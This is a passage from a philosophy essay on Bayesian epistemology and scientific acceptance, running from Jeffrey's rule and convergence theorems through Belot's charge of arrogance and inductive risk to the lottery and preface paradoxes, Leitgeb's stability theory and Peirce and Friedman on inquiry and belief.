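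These replies are consistent, but they require differences in probability that no experiment could detect. Williamson also imagined a second fair coin, first tossed at the same moment as the first coin's second toss. Its endless run of heads is the same kind of physical event as the first coin's, and it happens in step with the first coin's later tosses. Anyone who accepts infinitesimals must give the second coin's run a different probability from either the first coin's full run or its run from the second toss onward. According to *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025), Alexander Pruss argues that one can always replace a set of infinitesimal probabilities with another that supports all the same decisions, which makes any particular choice look arbitrary.

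A scientist can learn without regularity. Suppose Ruth knows nothing about a coin's bias and spreads her credence evenly over all the biases from 0 to 1. After n heads in a row, her credence that the next toss will land heads is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.99 after 98 heads. Her credence that the next k tosses will all land heads is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). This shrinks towards 0 as k grows, so she always gives an endless run of heads a credence of 0, yet every toss changes her expectations. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, cites a more general theorem by the statistician David Freedman. For chance processes with finitely many possible outcomes, Bayesian credences converge on the true chances if and only if the starting credences give some probability to every region around those chances, however small, so the exact truth can have a credence of 0. For a short list of explanations, such as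 the laboratory's, this condition amounts to Cromwell's rule.

### Certain evidence and Jeffrey's rule

Ordinary updating breaks Cromwell's rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that when a person learns E, she gives a credence of 0 to every possibility incompatible with it. Her credence in E is then 1, and by the argument above it stays there. So even a Bayesian who began with an open mind becomes permanently certain of something new with every observation. If Joost updates on the claim that the drugged mice lived longer and then finds that someone had swapped the cage labels, he cannot lower his credence in that claim.

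He could have updated on something safer, such as the claim that the record book shows longer lives for those mice. But he may have misread the book, and if he retreats to how the page looked to him, he may misremember that. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher who also held that scientists accept no hypotheses and only assign them probabilities, proposed a rule for evidence that is less than certain. If an experience changes a person's credence in E to x, her new credence in any claim H should be

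P′(H) = P(H | E) × x + P(H | not E) × (1 − x).

When x = 1, this is ordinary updating.

Suppose Joost has a credence of 0.9 in D and 0.1 in A. Let E be the result that undrugged mice on small rations live as long as drugged ones. E has a probability of 0.08 if D is true and 0.8 if A is true, so his credence in E is 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.152. If he became certain of E, his credence in D would fall to 0.072/0.152, or about 0.474. If he became certain that E was false, it would rise to 0.828/0.848, or about 0.976. Suppose instead that someone from the second laboratory telephones on a bad line, leaving him with a credence of 0.8 that she reported E. If he takes that as his credence in E itself, his credence in D becomes 0.474 × 0.8 + 0.976 × 0.2, or about 0.57.

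The next day he learns that she had been talking about another experiment, and his credence in E returns to 0.152. The rule gives 0.474 × 0.152 + 0.976 × 0.848 = 0.90, which is his original credence. If he had become certain of E during the phone call, he could not have used the rule to reverse the update.

Jeffrey's rule has problems too. It does not determine the new credence x, so two people could hear the same call, arrive at 0.8 and 0.6, and both obey the rule. The order of experiences can also matter. If one look at a smudged figure leaves Joost with a credence of 0.8 that it is a 7, and a second look leaves him at 0.6, he ends at 0.6. With the looks reversed, he ends at 0.8. Defenders reply that the numbers 0.8 and 0.6 already mix what he saw with what he thought before. If he started at 0.5, the first look multiplied his odds by 4 and the second by 0.375. These factors give final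 odds of 1.5 to 1 in either order. This is a good reply, but Joost must still judge how large each factor is.

The rule also assumes that the experience bears on H only through E. If the caller sounded as if she were hiding something about the mice's food, the call might change how strongly Joost thinks E supports A, and the formula would no longer apply. Someone already certain of D also stays certain under the rule, because if P(D) is 1, then P(D | E) and P(D | not E) are both 1, and so is any weighted average of them.

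### Levi on certainty that can be revised

Isaac Levi defended certainty in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). He thought that at any given time a person takes some claims for granted, gives them a credence of 1, and treats only possibilities consistent with them as serious. But he denied that being certain now commits her to being certain later. She may have good reason to give up a claim, and he thought this needs a separate account because Bayes' rule covers only adding claims.

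Levi recognised two main reasons for giving up a certainty. An observation may contradict what a person takes for granted, so she must drop something to be consistent. Or a rival theory may deserve consideration, and she cannot consider it fairly while she counts it as impossible. Lin (2022), in *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*, records that axioms by Levi and William Harper for changing certainties later became standard axioms for changing all-or-nothing beliefs.

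Suppose Marta is certain of D when the three results arrive, with the probabilities that Joost used. The chance of three such results is 0.08³, or about 0.0005, if D is true, and 0.8³, or about 0.5, if A is true. The results are very surprising for Marta, but they do not contradict D, so consistency does not require her to change anything. However, A explains them far better, which is a reason to consider it. So she stops taking D for granted, without yet believing A, and asks what credence in D the rest of her information supports. She ends up with the credence she would have had if she had never been certain, which is 0.09 if that information would have supported 0.99 before the experiments, and 0.001 if it would have supported 0.5.

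This shows that the last row of the table is a problem only for certainty combined with the assumption that credences never change except by updating. But Marta has to work out how probable D would have been if she had not been sure of it, and she can't get that number from her present credences, which give D a probability of 1. Levi thought people have standing commitments about which credences go with which bodies of information. These would supply the number, though a real researcher might find it hard to say what hers are.

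It is also unclear why Marta should consider A at all, since she is certain that it is false. Levi answers that giving up D adds no false belief and so risks no error. She loses information, but she may judge the loss worthwhile. She can therefore reasonably give up D, but Levi's account does not determine when she must. Under Bayes' rule, a person who starts at 0.99 is at even odds after two results. Under Levi's account, Marta might reasonably hold out for longer, and a stubborn person could hold out forever while claiming to follow him. Bayes' rule has a similar gap, because it moves credence only among explanations a person has already thought of. If someone suggests that the drug works by killing a gut parasite, Joost must take some credence from his 0.02 for "everything else", and the rule does not determine how much.

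Levi's view suits some claims better than others. Taken literally, a credence of 1 in D means that Marta would bet her house against one cent on it. Few researchers would do that for an explanation they are still testing, but they might for the claim that their animals are mice. The view also gives a simple account of evidence. Joost could take the telephone report as certain, then drop it when he learned of the misunderstanding and return to 0.9, the same credence that Jeffrey's rule gave him.

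### How Bayesians come to agree

Starting credences can look arbitrary, and critics of Bayesian methods complain that science should not depend on them. Bayesians usually reply that shared evidence overwhelms the differences. If three people start with credences in D of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, then after six results that each favour A over D by ten to one, all three have credences in D below 0.0001.

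Evidence rarely all points one way, but mixed evidence can still strongly support a conclusion. Suppose a coin is biased two to one, but we don't know whether towards heads or tails. Each head doubles the odds that the bias is towards heads, and each tail halves them. If the bias is towards heads, 60 tosses will produce about 40 heads and 20 tails. The net 20 doublings multiply the odds by about a million.

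The statistician Leonard Savage proved a general version of this in 1954, and Cisewski and colleagues review its conditions. It applies to a finite group of people considering a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one. Nobody may give any hypothesis a credence of 0 or 1. They must share the results of repeated random samples and agree on how probable each hypothesis makes each result. The hypotheses must also make different predictions. Then, as the samples accumulate, the probability that everyone's credence concentrates on the true hypothesis approaches 1. Belot gives an example that fails the last condition. A person who hears only whether each toss of a coin landed heads or tails will learn the coin's bias but never whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter.

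Savage's theorem assumes that people agree on how probable each hypothesis makes the results, which is the condition most often in doubt in a scientific dispute. If Marta thinks that the undrugged mice at the second laboratory came from an unusually healthy breed, she will take their long lives as weaker evidence for the appetite explanation than Joost will. The theorem does not cover that disagreement, and it puts no limit on how long people take to converge. Someone who began with odds of 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of D will still be sure of it at the end of a career.

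David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962) removed the need for random samples. They considered two people who agree about which events have probability 0 and whose credences are countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. They proved that each person should be certain that their credences will merge, in the strong sense that the largest difference between them about any event shrinks to 0. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) describes agreement about which events have probability 0 as the classical sense in which two people start close enough together. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that countable additivity matters too, with an example of credences that lack it and fail to merge.

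So the theorem doesn't cover two people who are certain of opposite things. Cisewski and colleagues adapt an idea of Levi's to include them. Each person replaces her credences with a weighted average of everyone's, in which her own can have any weight less than 1. If Marta is certain of D and a rival is certain of A, and she gives the rival's view a weight of 0.01, her credence in D becomes 0.99. Three results then lower it to 0.09. Even a very small weight on the rival's view is enough for evidence to change her mind, although she gives up her certainty by adding it.

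They also use agreement as a test of modesty. A person who thinks every morning that the world will probably end that afternoon breaks no rule of probability, but sharing ordinary evidence can settle her disagreements only with similarly pessimistic people. Among people who agree about which events have probability 0, the theorems guarantee that some groups will converge all at once, but for larger groups they may guarantee only that each pair will converge.

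Having an open mind can also fail to lead to the truth. Freedman showed that when a process has infinitely many possible outcomes, a person can give some probability to every region around the true hypothesis about the chances, and yet her credence can concentrate around a false one as data come in. For any true hypothesis and any false one, some starting credences have this result. Other starting credences for the same problem do lead to the truth, so it matters how a person spreads her credence as well as whether she rules anything out.

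### Belot's charge of arrogance

The theorems about reaching the truth show that a Bayesian must be certain, by her own credences, that she will reach it, but they do not guarantee that she will. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, explains the appeal of this result, which is that anyone who accepts the rules of probability cannot consistently doubt that she will learn from experience. Belot considers this a defect and argues that Bayesian theory makes a kind of arrogance, or "orgulity" (an old word for pride), compulsory.

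His examples are questions that no finite amount of data can settle. Suppose Ruth watches a machine print 0s and 1s and wants to know whether it will eventually print only 0s. She gives half her credence to the machine using a fair coin that never breaks, and half to it using a fair coin that breaks at some point and produces only 0s from then on. If the coin breaks, she thinks the probability is 1/2 that it was broken from the start, 1/4 that it breaks after one digit, 1/8 after two, and so on. Nine 0s in a row raise her credence that the 0s will go on forever from 0.5 to 0.997. Then the machine prints a 1, and her credence falls to 0.001. Eleven more 0s raise it to 0.57, and another 1 lowers it again.

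Someone who controls the machine can keep this up forever by making each run of 0s one digit longer than everything before it. The 1s never stop, so the right answer is no, but Ruth never settles on it. Belot proves that for every Bayesian there are infinitely many sequences on which she fails to reach the truth about a question of this kind. If she is open-minded, meaning that further data could always push her credence below one half or raise it to at least one half, the sequences on which she fails are typical.

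Belot uses "typical" to mean topologically large, which a game can illustrate. Two players take turns adding blocks of digits to a sequence, and the second player wins if the finished sequence defeats Ruth. The second player can win whatever the first does, yet Ruth's credence that she will meet such a sequence is 0.

Belot accepts that non-Bayesian methods also fail on these questions, but he objects that a Bayesian cannot admit that she might fail. He rejects the reply that the sequences on which she fails are far-fetched sceptical scenarios. In his example, a scientist tries to find out whether the motion of Saturn's moon Hyperion repeats or is chaotic by recording, second by second, which of two points on the moon is closer to Saturn. Chaotic motion could look like repeating motion for long stretches.

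Ruth's certainty is reasonable on her own assumptions. If the coin is fair, the chance that a run of 0s longer than everything before it starts right after the Mth digit is 1/2^(M+1). These chances shrink so fast that she should expect only a few such runs in the whole sequence. But she cannot assign even a small credence to facing an opponent who will defeat her for ever.

Cisewski and colleagues reply that Belot uses the wrong standard for what counts as a typical sequence. Sequences in which the proportion of heads settles at one half are topologically rare, so by his standard anyone who thinks a coin is fair would count as arrogant for expecting one. A person who gave probability 0 to everything topologically rare would have to be certain that the proportion of heads will swing forever between values near 0 and values near 1, and no data would change her mind. This is a strong objection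 to using topology as a general test of modesty. It is a weaker reply to the complaint that being certain of success is odd when no finite data can settle the question.

Elga (2016), in *Bayesian humility*, answers Belot by giving up countable additivity. Without it, every whole number in a lottery can have probability 0 of winning, even though one of them is certain to win. In Elga's example, as Cisewski and colleagues reconstruct it, a coin changes its bias at a toss chosen by such a lottery. An observer gives half her credence to a change from one head in ten to nine in ten, and half to the reverse. If she sees about one head in ten, she becomes nearly certain that the long-run proportion is nine in ten, because she always expects the change to come later. Once the change has happened, the tosses mislead her permanently. She can therefore doubt that she will reach the truth while obeying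 the remaining rules of probability.

Cisewski and colleagues object that Elga's agent is never humble during the inquiry, because she is always sure that the coin has not yet changed and so that she is on the right track. In their variant, where the coin is fair until the change, she is humble, but nothing she sees ever moves her from even odds. They add that people who give up countable additivity can become ever more certain of opposite hypotheses as their shared sample grows, whatever it contains, and can know this in advance. Elga shows that humility is consistent, but a scientific community that gave up countable additivity to achieve it could lose the agreement theorems. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) is a recent contribution to the open question of exactly how countable additivity relates to convergence.

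Simon Huttegger tries to keep the standard rules. In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, he argued that Belot's worry largely disappears if convergence is about learning from a large but finite number of observations. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), he uses infinitely large and infinitely small numbers to separate questions that finite evidence can approximately answer from questions that it cannot. For some of the latter, a Bayesian can then give failure a positive probability that is not infinitesimal. Zaffora Blando keeps the ordinary numbers and finds that success is typical for several classes of question whose answers depend smoothly enough on the digits, but that every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which success is not typical.

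Both lines of work trace the problem to questions like Ruth's. She can find out whether the machine will print a 1 among its next ten thousand digits by waiting. But she could reasonably doubt that any amount of data will lead her to the right answer about whether the 1s will ever stop, and standard Bayesian theory does not let her express that doubt as a credence.

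## From a high probability to a flat conclusion

A scientist whose credences are all below 1 still has to decide how to end a paper. Joost could write "The drug slows ageing in mice", or he could report only that the drug explanation has a probability of 0.9. Philosophers of science began arguing about this choice in the 1950s, after a related question came up in ethics.

### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, tried to show that ethical judgements are part of scientific method. It was already common to point out that scientists' values influence which problems they study. Defenders of value-free science replied that choosing a problem comes before the scientific work. Rudner's argument is about the work itself:

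1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make ethical judgements.

Rudner says we want much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. He also asks how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists required that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they did not require a higher one.

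He thinks statistical tests show this clearly. A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level will find an "effect" in about one in twenty experiments where there is none. No theory requires 5 per cent, so choosing it means choosing how much risk of error to tolerate. Premise 4 amounts to the belief threshold W / (R + W) with ethical harms included in W.

### Jeffrey's vaccine

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that the conclusion follows if scientists accept hypotheses, and took this as a reason to deny that scientists should accept them. In his example, tests on a sample of polio vaccine make it probable that the whole batch is free of active virus. Whether this is probable enough to accept depends on what the vaccine is for, such as injecting a child or a pet monkey, and the hypothesis contains no information about that.

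Suppose a batch of vaccine has a 0.99 probability of being safe. If infecting a monkey would be 9 times as bad as protecting it would be good, a vet should use the batch when that probability is above 0.9. If the ratio for a child is 999 to 1, a doctor should wait until it is above 0.999. At 0.99 the vet should go ahead and the doctor should not, so a scientist who either accepts or rejects the batch as safe misleads one of them. Always using the strictest standard does not help, because it is too strict for every less demanding use. The problem is worse for scientific laws, because people rely on them in so many decisions that there is no single measure of how bad a mistake would be.

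Jeffrey's solution is for the scientist to give the drug company and the mouse breeder the probability and let each decide what to do. Joost's paper would then end with a probability of 0.9.

Jeffrey admitted that this view had great difficulties. It requires a satisfactory theory of how probable a body of evidence makes a hypothesis, and would be hard to apply even then. It also doesn't match science as we know it, since books on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them. He thought these difficulties might defeat his own view but could not save Rudner's.

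### Is a probability also a conclusion?

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's move, arguing that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted another hypothesis, namely that its probability is p. Jeffrey replied that scientists have no business accepting hypotheses of that kind either. His reply seems right about credences, because Joost can be 90 per cent confident in the drug explanation without accepting any claim about his confidence. But Jeffrey wants scientists to give their probabilities to other people. Once Joost publishes 0.9, he has made a statement that readers may act on and that could be wrong, since the evidence may support only 0.8.

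Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. The way advisers must report their results also matters. Suppose a panel requires its members to write "likely" for probabilities between 0.66 and 0.9 and "very likely" for anything higher. Joost, a panel member, has a confidence of about 0.9 and can't be more exact. He has to choose one of the phrases, and he can reasonably consider whether it would be worse to alarm people wrongly or to reassure them wrongly.

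The philosopher Carl Hempel used "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists also take this risk when they choose a method, describe the data and interpret them, before they have a probability to report.

One of her cases is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published it in 1978, and regulators relied heavily on its count of liver tumours in female rats. Pathologists re-examined the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and the count was different each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they decided by majority vote. Their reading led Maine to relax its regulations.

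A pathologist who calls every borderline growth benign will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, which endangers the public. If she calls them all malignant, industry may pay for unnecessary precautions. The usual remedy is to hide which dose each rat received, so that mistakes fall evenly on all the groups. That was impossible here because the two higher doses had visibly poisoned the liver, and most of the borderline growths were in the rats given those doses. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider which mistake would be worse.

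She does not think values may count as evidence. A pathologist who sees growths as benign because her client wants them to be is misusing her values. Values may only influence how a pathologist handles the risk of error.

Jeffrey's view might survive this if the pathologists published two counts, one with all the borderline growths as benign and one with all of them as malignant, and let the regulators choose. That would work for one doubtful decision, but ten either-or decisions would produce 1,024 versions of the results, and someone would have to decide which to report. So scientists cannot pass on every judgement about risk to their readers, though this doesn't show that they must end with a flat conclusion. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, accept that some formulations of the argument fail, but still think scientists face trade-offs that no formal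 method can resolve.

### Levi on accepting without acting

Isaac Levi argued in 1960 that scientists could accept hypotheses without making ethical judgements (*Must the scientist make value judgements?*, reprinted 1984). According to Audi's *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (1982), Levi mainly objected to Rudner's premise 4. A person can accept a hypothesis without any practical goal in mind, and then has no particular practical consequences of error to weigh. Accepting still requires some minimum probability, but the rules of scientific inference could set it, rather than the investigator's own values. In 1960 Levi left open whether those rules would give every investigator the same minimum.

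Audi uses Rudner's example of a drug to illustrate the distinction between accepting a claim and acting on it. A scientist may accept that the drug is not toxic, yet plan more tests and oppose its general use. She might still take it herself if her life depended on it. The distinction is persuasive when the scientist can keep her conclusion separate from what people do with it. Douglas replies to similar arguments that scientists have authority, so other people act on what they affirm. I expect this to matter much less for a paper on mouse metabolism than for one on dioxin.

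What would a minimum with no ethics in it look like? Levi proposed one in a 1967 book. In a simplified version, a question has n possible answers, and a person concludes that the truth is one of k of them. Her score for this conclusion is

P(the truth is one of the k) − q × k/n,

where q is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more she values a definite answer. Each answer that she keeps open adds its own probability to the score and costs q/n. So she should rule out exactly the answers with a probability below q/n.

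Joost gives his three answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. With q = 1 the cut-off is 1/3, and he concludes that the drug slows ageing. With q = 0.2 the cut-off is about 0.067, so he concludes only that it is either the drug or appetite. The calculation does not include anyone's health. But the formula does not determine q, so two scientists with the same evidence can still draw different conclusions because one is bolder.

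### The lottery and the preface

A simpler rule is to believe any claim whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold below 1. Philosophers often attribute this idea to John Locke. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* points out two serious drawbacks of this rule. A person who follows it can believe two claims separately but not together, and her beliefs can be inconsistent.

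Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, shows that believing every highly probable claim can lead to contradictory beliefs. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and Ruth believes any claim with a probability above 0.99. Each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing, so she believes of each one that it will lose. She also believes that one of them will win. These 1,001 beliefs cannot all be true. Together, the first 1,000 imply that every ticket will lose, which has probability 0. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 doesn't solve the problem, because in a lottery with 20,000 tickets each has a probability of 0.99995 of losing.

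David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, is closer to ordinary research. Suppose Marta writes a paper that makes 100 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the paper probably contains a mistake. If the threshold for belief is 0.95, she believes each claim but does not believe that all of them are true. If she makes 300 such claims, the probability of at least one mistake is about 0.951, so she believes each claim and also believes that at least one of them is false.

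### Living with inconsistent beliefs

Kyburg and Richard Foley keep the threshold and drop the demand that all of a person's beliefs be consistent. On their view, Ruth may believe of each ticket that it will lose and also believe that one will win. The beliefs can't all be true, but that is no reason for her to abandon any particular one, and if she abandoned all of them she would lose many true beliefs.

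Inconsistent beliefs are worrying because anything follows logically from them. But Ruth would have to combine her beliefs to derive an absurd conclusion, and the rule doesn't let her combine as many as she likes. If each of n claims has a probability above t, the probability that at least one is false is below n(1 − t). Inconsistent claims must include a false one, so for them this probability is 1, and n must be greater than 1/(1 − t). With a threshold of 0.99, it takes more than 100 beliefs to produce an inconsistency. Short arguments remain fairly safe, since a conclusion that follows from five premises, each more probable than 0.99, has a probability above 0.95.

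This view fits scientific writing reasonably well. Marta can state each of her 100 findings flatly and honestly add that there is probably a mistake among them, though she can't present them together as one account she believes. But the view also weakens the logical pressure on her to revise her beliefs. If her findings together imply something that turns out to be false, she can keep believing all of them until she can tell which is wrong. That is often sensible, but she still has a reason to look for the mistake.

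### Leitgeb on stable belief

Hannes Leitgeb wants to keep both consistency and the freedom to combine beliefs. His stability theory starts with the strongest claim a person believes, B, from which all her other beliefs follow. B must remain more probable than one half given any evidence consistent with it. The evidence that would lower B's probability most leaves open only B's least probable case and everything B rules out. So, when B's probability is below 1, B meets the requirement if and only if each possibility it allows is more probable than all the possibilities it rules out put together.

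Joost shows how demanding this can be. Before the telephone call about the small-rations experiment, his credences are divided among four possibilities:

| | Bad result for the drug | Good result for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Drug explanation true | 0.072 | 0.828 |
| Appetite explanation true | 0.08 | 0.02 |

If B is just the drug explanation, its least probable case has a probability of 0.072, which is less than the 0.1 probability that B is false. So B fails, because the bad result would push Joost's credence in the drug explanation below one half. If B is "the drug explanation is true and the result will be good", it passes, since 0.828 is more than 0.172. So Joost can believe the drug explanation only if he also believes that the experiment will support it. If he isn't willing to predict that, he should not yet end his paper with a flat conclusion.

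The lottery paradox disappears. If Ruth rules out ticket 1,000, each remaining ticket has a 0.001 probability of winning, which is no greater than the probability she has ruled out. So she may believe only that some ticket will win.

The preface causes more trouble. If Marta distinguishes every combination of true and false claims, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. She can't believe that all 100 claims are true, because the probability of that is only 0.37. Nor can she believe that at most one is false, because each combination with one false claim has a probability of about 0.004, less than the 0.26 probability that two or more are false. The same problem arises each time she allows for one more false claim, until the only combination left to rule out is the one in which all 100 are false. So she can believe only that at least one claim is true, although each has a probability of 0.99.

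She does much better if she only asks how many of her claims are false.

| Number of false claims | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 |
| 1 | 0.370 |
| 2 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 0.061 |
| 4 or more | 0.018 |

She can now believe that at most one claim is false, since 0.366 is more than the 0.264 she rules out. More cautiously, she can believe that at most three are false, which has a probability of 0.98. Leitgeb similarly suggests that someone who writes such a book commits herself to most of it being true. A paper could include a bound like this in its conclusion, and readers would learn more from it than from the usual remark that any remaining errors are the author's own.

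Oddly, though, Marta's beliefs depend on how finely she divides the possibilities. If Ruth considers only whether ticket 17 will win, she may believe that it will lose, but she must drop that belief when she considers the other tickets one by one. Levi's rule has the same feature. Leitgeb accepts this dependence on context, but it means that two scientists with the same credences can reach different conclusions because they framed the question differently.

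Julia Staffel objects that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational belief. Suppose we know only that 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard joined a riot. The claim that a particular prisoner joined it is stable if we ask only about him, but it seems wrong to conclude from the numbers alone that he is guilty. *In defense of beliefs as stably high credences*, a thesis from the University of Tartu, replies that a conviction also requires an account of how the person committed the crime, so a court would not convict on statistics alone. This may answer the objection for courts, but it adds a requirement to Leitgeb's theory.

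### Kaplan and Jones on defending a claim

Mark Kaplan separates acceptance from high probability altogether. Jones quotes his definition, on which someone accepts a claim P if she "would defend P were her aim to defend the truth". As a Bayesian, Kaplan thinks that a scientist's credence is her whole view of how likely a theory is, and that accepting the theory is a further decision about what to do with it.

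On this view, Ruth has no reason to defend all 1,000 claims that a ticket will lose together with the claim that one will win, because she would be certain to defend something false. Marta might well defend her whole paper, even though the probability that it is all true is only 0.37, because it says a great deal about the subject. The definition doesn't settle how much risk of error she should accept to say more. *Subjective Probability and Acceptance* also criticizes Kaplan for never explaining "defending" in detail. Audi notes that a person can accept something in this sense without believing it, because she would defend obvious consequences of her beliefs that she has never thought about.

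If Kaplan is right, readers should take the last line of a paper as a claim that its author is prepared to defend, and should not infer that she thinks it very probable. She could also state her credence, which would satisfy Jeffrey.

This conflicts with Jones's view that scientists generally believe the theories they favour. He grants that there are good reasons why their commitments should be merely practical, including the lottery and preface paradoxes and the fact that theories idealise and face anomalies. But whether scientists do believe their theories is an empirical question. He adds to his argument from the biochemists that if a scientist tells us he believes a theory because he invented it and wants to be famous, we assume he is joking or doesn't really believe it.

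Jones finds scientists in other fields reluctant to accept such explanations of their own views too. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote a history of research on the fossils of the Burgess Shale in Canada. A reviewer, James Gleick, noticed that Gould explained an earlier scientist's mistakes by his cultural prejudices, but his own colleagues' views by the fossils. Jonas Salk, who developed a polio vaccine, admitted in his foreword to a sociological study of a laboratory at his institute that he found the book painful in places. Jones acknowledges that he would need more systematic evidence to establish his claim.

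These cases are weaker evidence against Kaplan's view than against the comparison with lawyers, because his definition of acceptance already includes the aim of defending the truth. A scientist who accepted a theory in his sense would also dislike hearing that she held it for the sake of her career. To tell the two views apart, one would have to ask scientists how probable they think their published conclusions are. An author who defends a conclusion to which she gives a probability of 0.37 may well accept it in Kaplan's sense, but it would be strange to say that she believes it.

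## Closing a question and reopening it

After publishing a conclusion, a scientist can keep testing it or turn to something else. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who founded pragmatism, described this choice in two ways that seem to conflict. He held in 1877 that inquiry ends in belief, but he said in 1898 that scientists should not, properly speaking, believe their results at all.

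### Peirce on belief in science

Peirce, in *The Fixation of Belief*, described inquiry as a struggle to escape doubt, an uneasy state that drives a person to look for an answer. Belief is a calm state, a habit that will guide her actions when the occasion arises, and once it replaces doubt, nothing prompts her to keep looking. Peirce wrote that people imagine they want a true opinion, but a firm one satisfies them whether or not it is true. He also thought that only real doubt starts an inquiry, so rewriting a claim as a question is not enough, and he saw no purpose in arguing about a point after everyone is convinced of it. So Marta's belief in the drug explanation would end her inquiry into it until something, such as a surprising result, made her doubt it.

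In an 1898 lecture, Peirce declared that belief "has no place in science at all". Hookway, in *Belief, Confidence, and the Method of Science*, explains that Peirce meant full belief, a willingness to act on a claim in a vital crisis. A scientist only adds a claim to the premises she proposes to use, and she is ready to remove it when experience goes against it. If she calls it an established truth, she means that no competent person disputes it today.

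Hookway thinks the conflict arises because Peirce's 1877 essay gave belief two features that don't always occur together: a disposition to act and a settled state in which a person stops inquiring. In science, a researcher can stop testing a claim and rely on it when she tests others, without staking anything vital on its truth. Peirce wrote that the "economy of endeavour" calls for inquiry into such claims to cease for the time being. Researchers have to treat some claims this way, because if they kept testing every instrument and every earlier observation, they would never get round to testing a theory. The scientist therefore accepts the claim and closes the question, as Nkechi might, without believing it in Peirce's sense.

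Hookway also rereads the main argument of Peirce's 1877 essay. Peirce compared the scientific method with other ways of settling opinion, such as clinging to what one already thinks or obeying an authority, and concluded that only science produces lasting beliefs. But science may not produce them until long after the inquirer's death, and Peirce came to think that the method gives her no reason to call today's conclusions true or even probable. Hookway suggests that the argument works only for people who want to keep their reasoning under rational control. In practical matters, where a person needs an answer soon, the later Peirce let instinct and sentiment settle belief.

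Peirce had two reasons for keeping full belief out of science. Belief has causes the believer does not know about, so she cannot fully control it. And someone who has staked a lot on a claim will be dismayed by its refutation, whereas a scientist should be glad to be rid of an error. Hookway imagines a microbiologist who invests his life savings in a commercial use of his own discovery. Hookway finds Peirce's worry excessive, since other scientists have not invested and can test the claim themselves. He also doubts that anyone could devote her life to science if she merely hoped that it makes progress.

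Migotti (2005), in *The Key to Peirce's View of the Role of Belief*, defends Peirce by distinguishing a practical, committed way of holding something true from a theoretical, provisional one. A scientist may close a question while holding the answer true in either way. Whether her attitude counts as belief seems less important than whether she would change it given contrary evidence.

### Friedman's rule against inquiring while believing

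Friedman's view is closer to that of the 1877 essay. Friedman (2019), in *Inquiry and Belief*, holds that a person ought not to inquire into a question while believing a complete answer to it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is inquiring into a question only if she has a questioning attitude towards it, such as curiosity or wondering.
2. It is very hard to make sense of someone who is fully aware of believing a complete answer to a question and still wonders what the answer is.
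3. When it is hard to make sense of anyone holding two attitudes together in full awareness, this is evidence that the attitudes are incoherent, as believing a claim and its denial are.
4. Other things being equal, a person ought not to have incoherent attitudes.
5. So she ought not to inquire into a question while believing a complete answer to it.

Friedman supports premise 1 with an actor who prepares for a role by following a detective and copying everything he does. The actor knocks on the same doors but is not trying to find out who robbed the bank. For premise 2 she uses the fictional detective Inspector Morse, who believes he shot a doctor because an enemy has planted false memories in his mind. To avoid suspicion, Morse goes to the scene and questions witnesses, but he is only pretending to investigate, because he thinks he knows who did it.

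The rule forbids only believing a complete answer to a question while inquiring into that question. Friedman does not say which of the two a person should give up, and she allows people to inquire tomorrow into what they believe today. The rule also does not apply to partial answers. Someone who believes only that the cause is either the drug or appetite can still ask which it is.

It does not apply to credences either. If someone tosses four fair coins out of sight, your credence that they did not all land heads should be 15/16, or 0.9375, but you can still reasonably wonder whether they did. Friedman argues that even a very high credence does not settle a question. So Joost, whose credence is 0.9, could keep investigating without being incoherent. When he gives the cages to another project, he drops the question without answering it, a state Friedman calls being "at rest".

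Friedman had already argued, in *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017), that a person is inquiring into a question if and only if she is suspending judgement about it. It sounds wrong to say "I know who won the election, but I'm curious about who won." One explanation is that curiosity includes suspending judgement, so the speaker would be both believing an answer and staying neutral about it.

Friedman also counts suspending judgement about a question as inquiring into it, in a loose sense of "inquiring". A person who suspends judgement has the question on her agenda and is alert to information about it, even if she is doing nothing to answer it. Friedman points out that inquiring and suspending judgement can become inappropriate together. If you learn that Thomas Jefferson had no Ferrari, it makes no sense to investigate or suspend judgement about what colour his Ferrari was.

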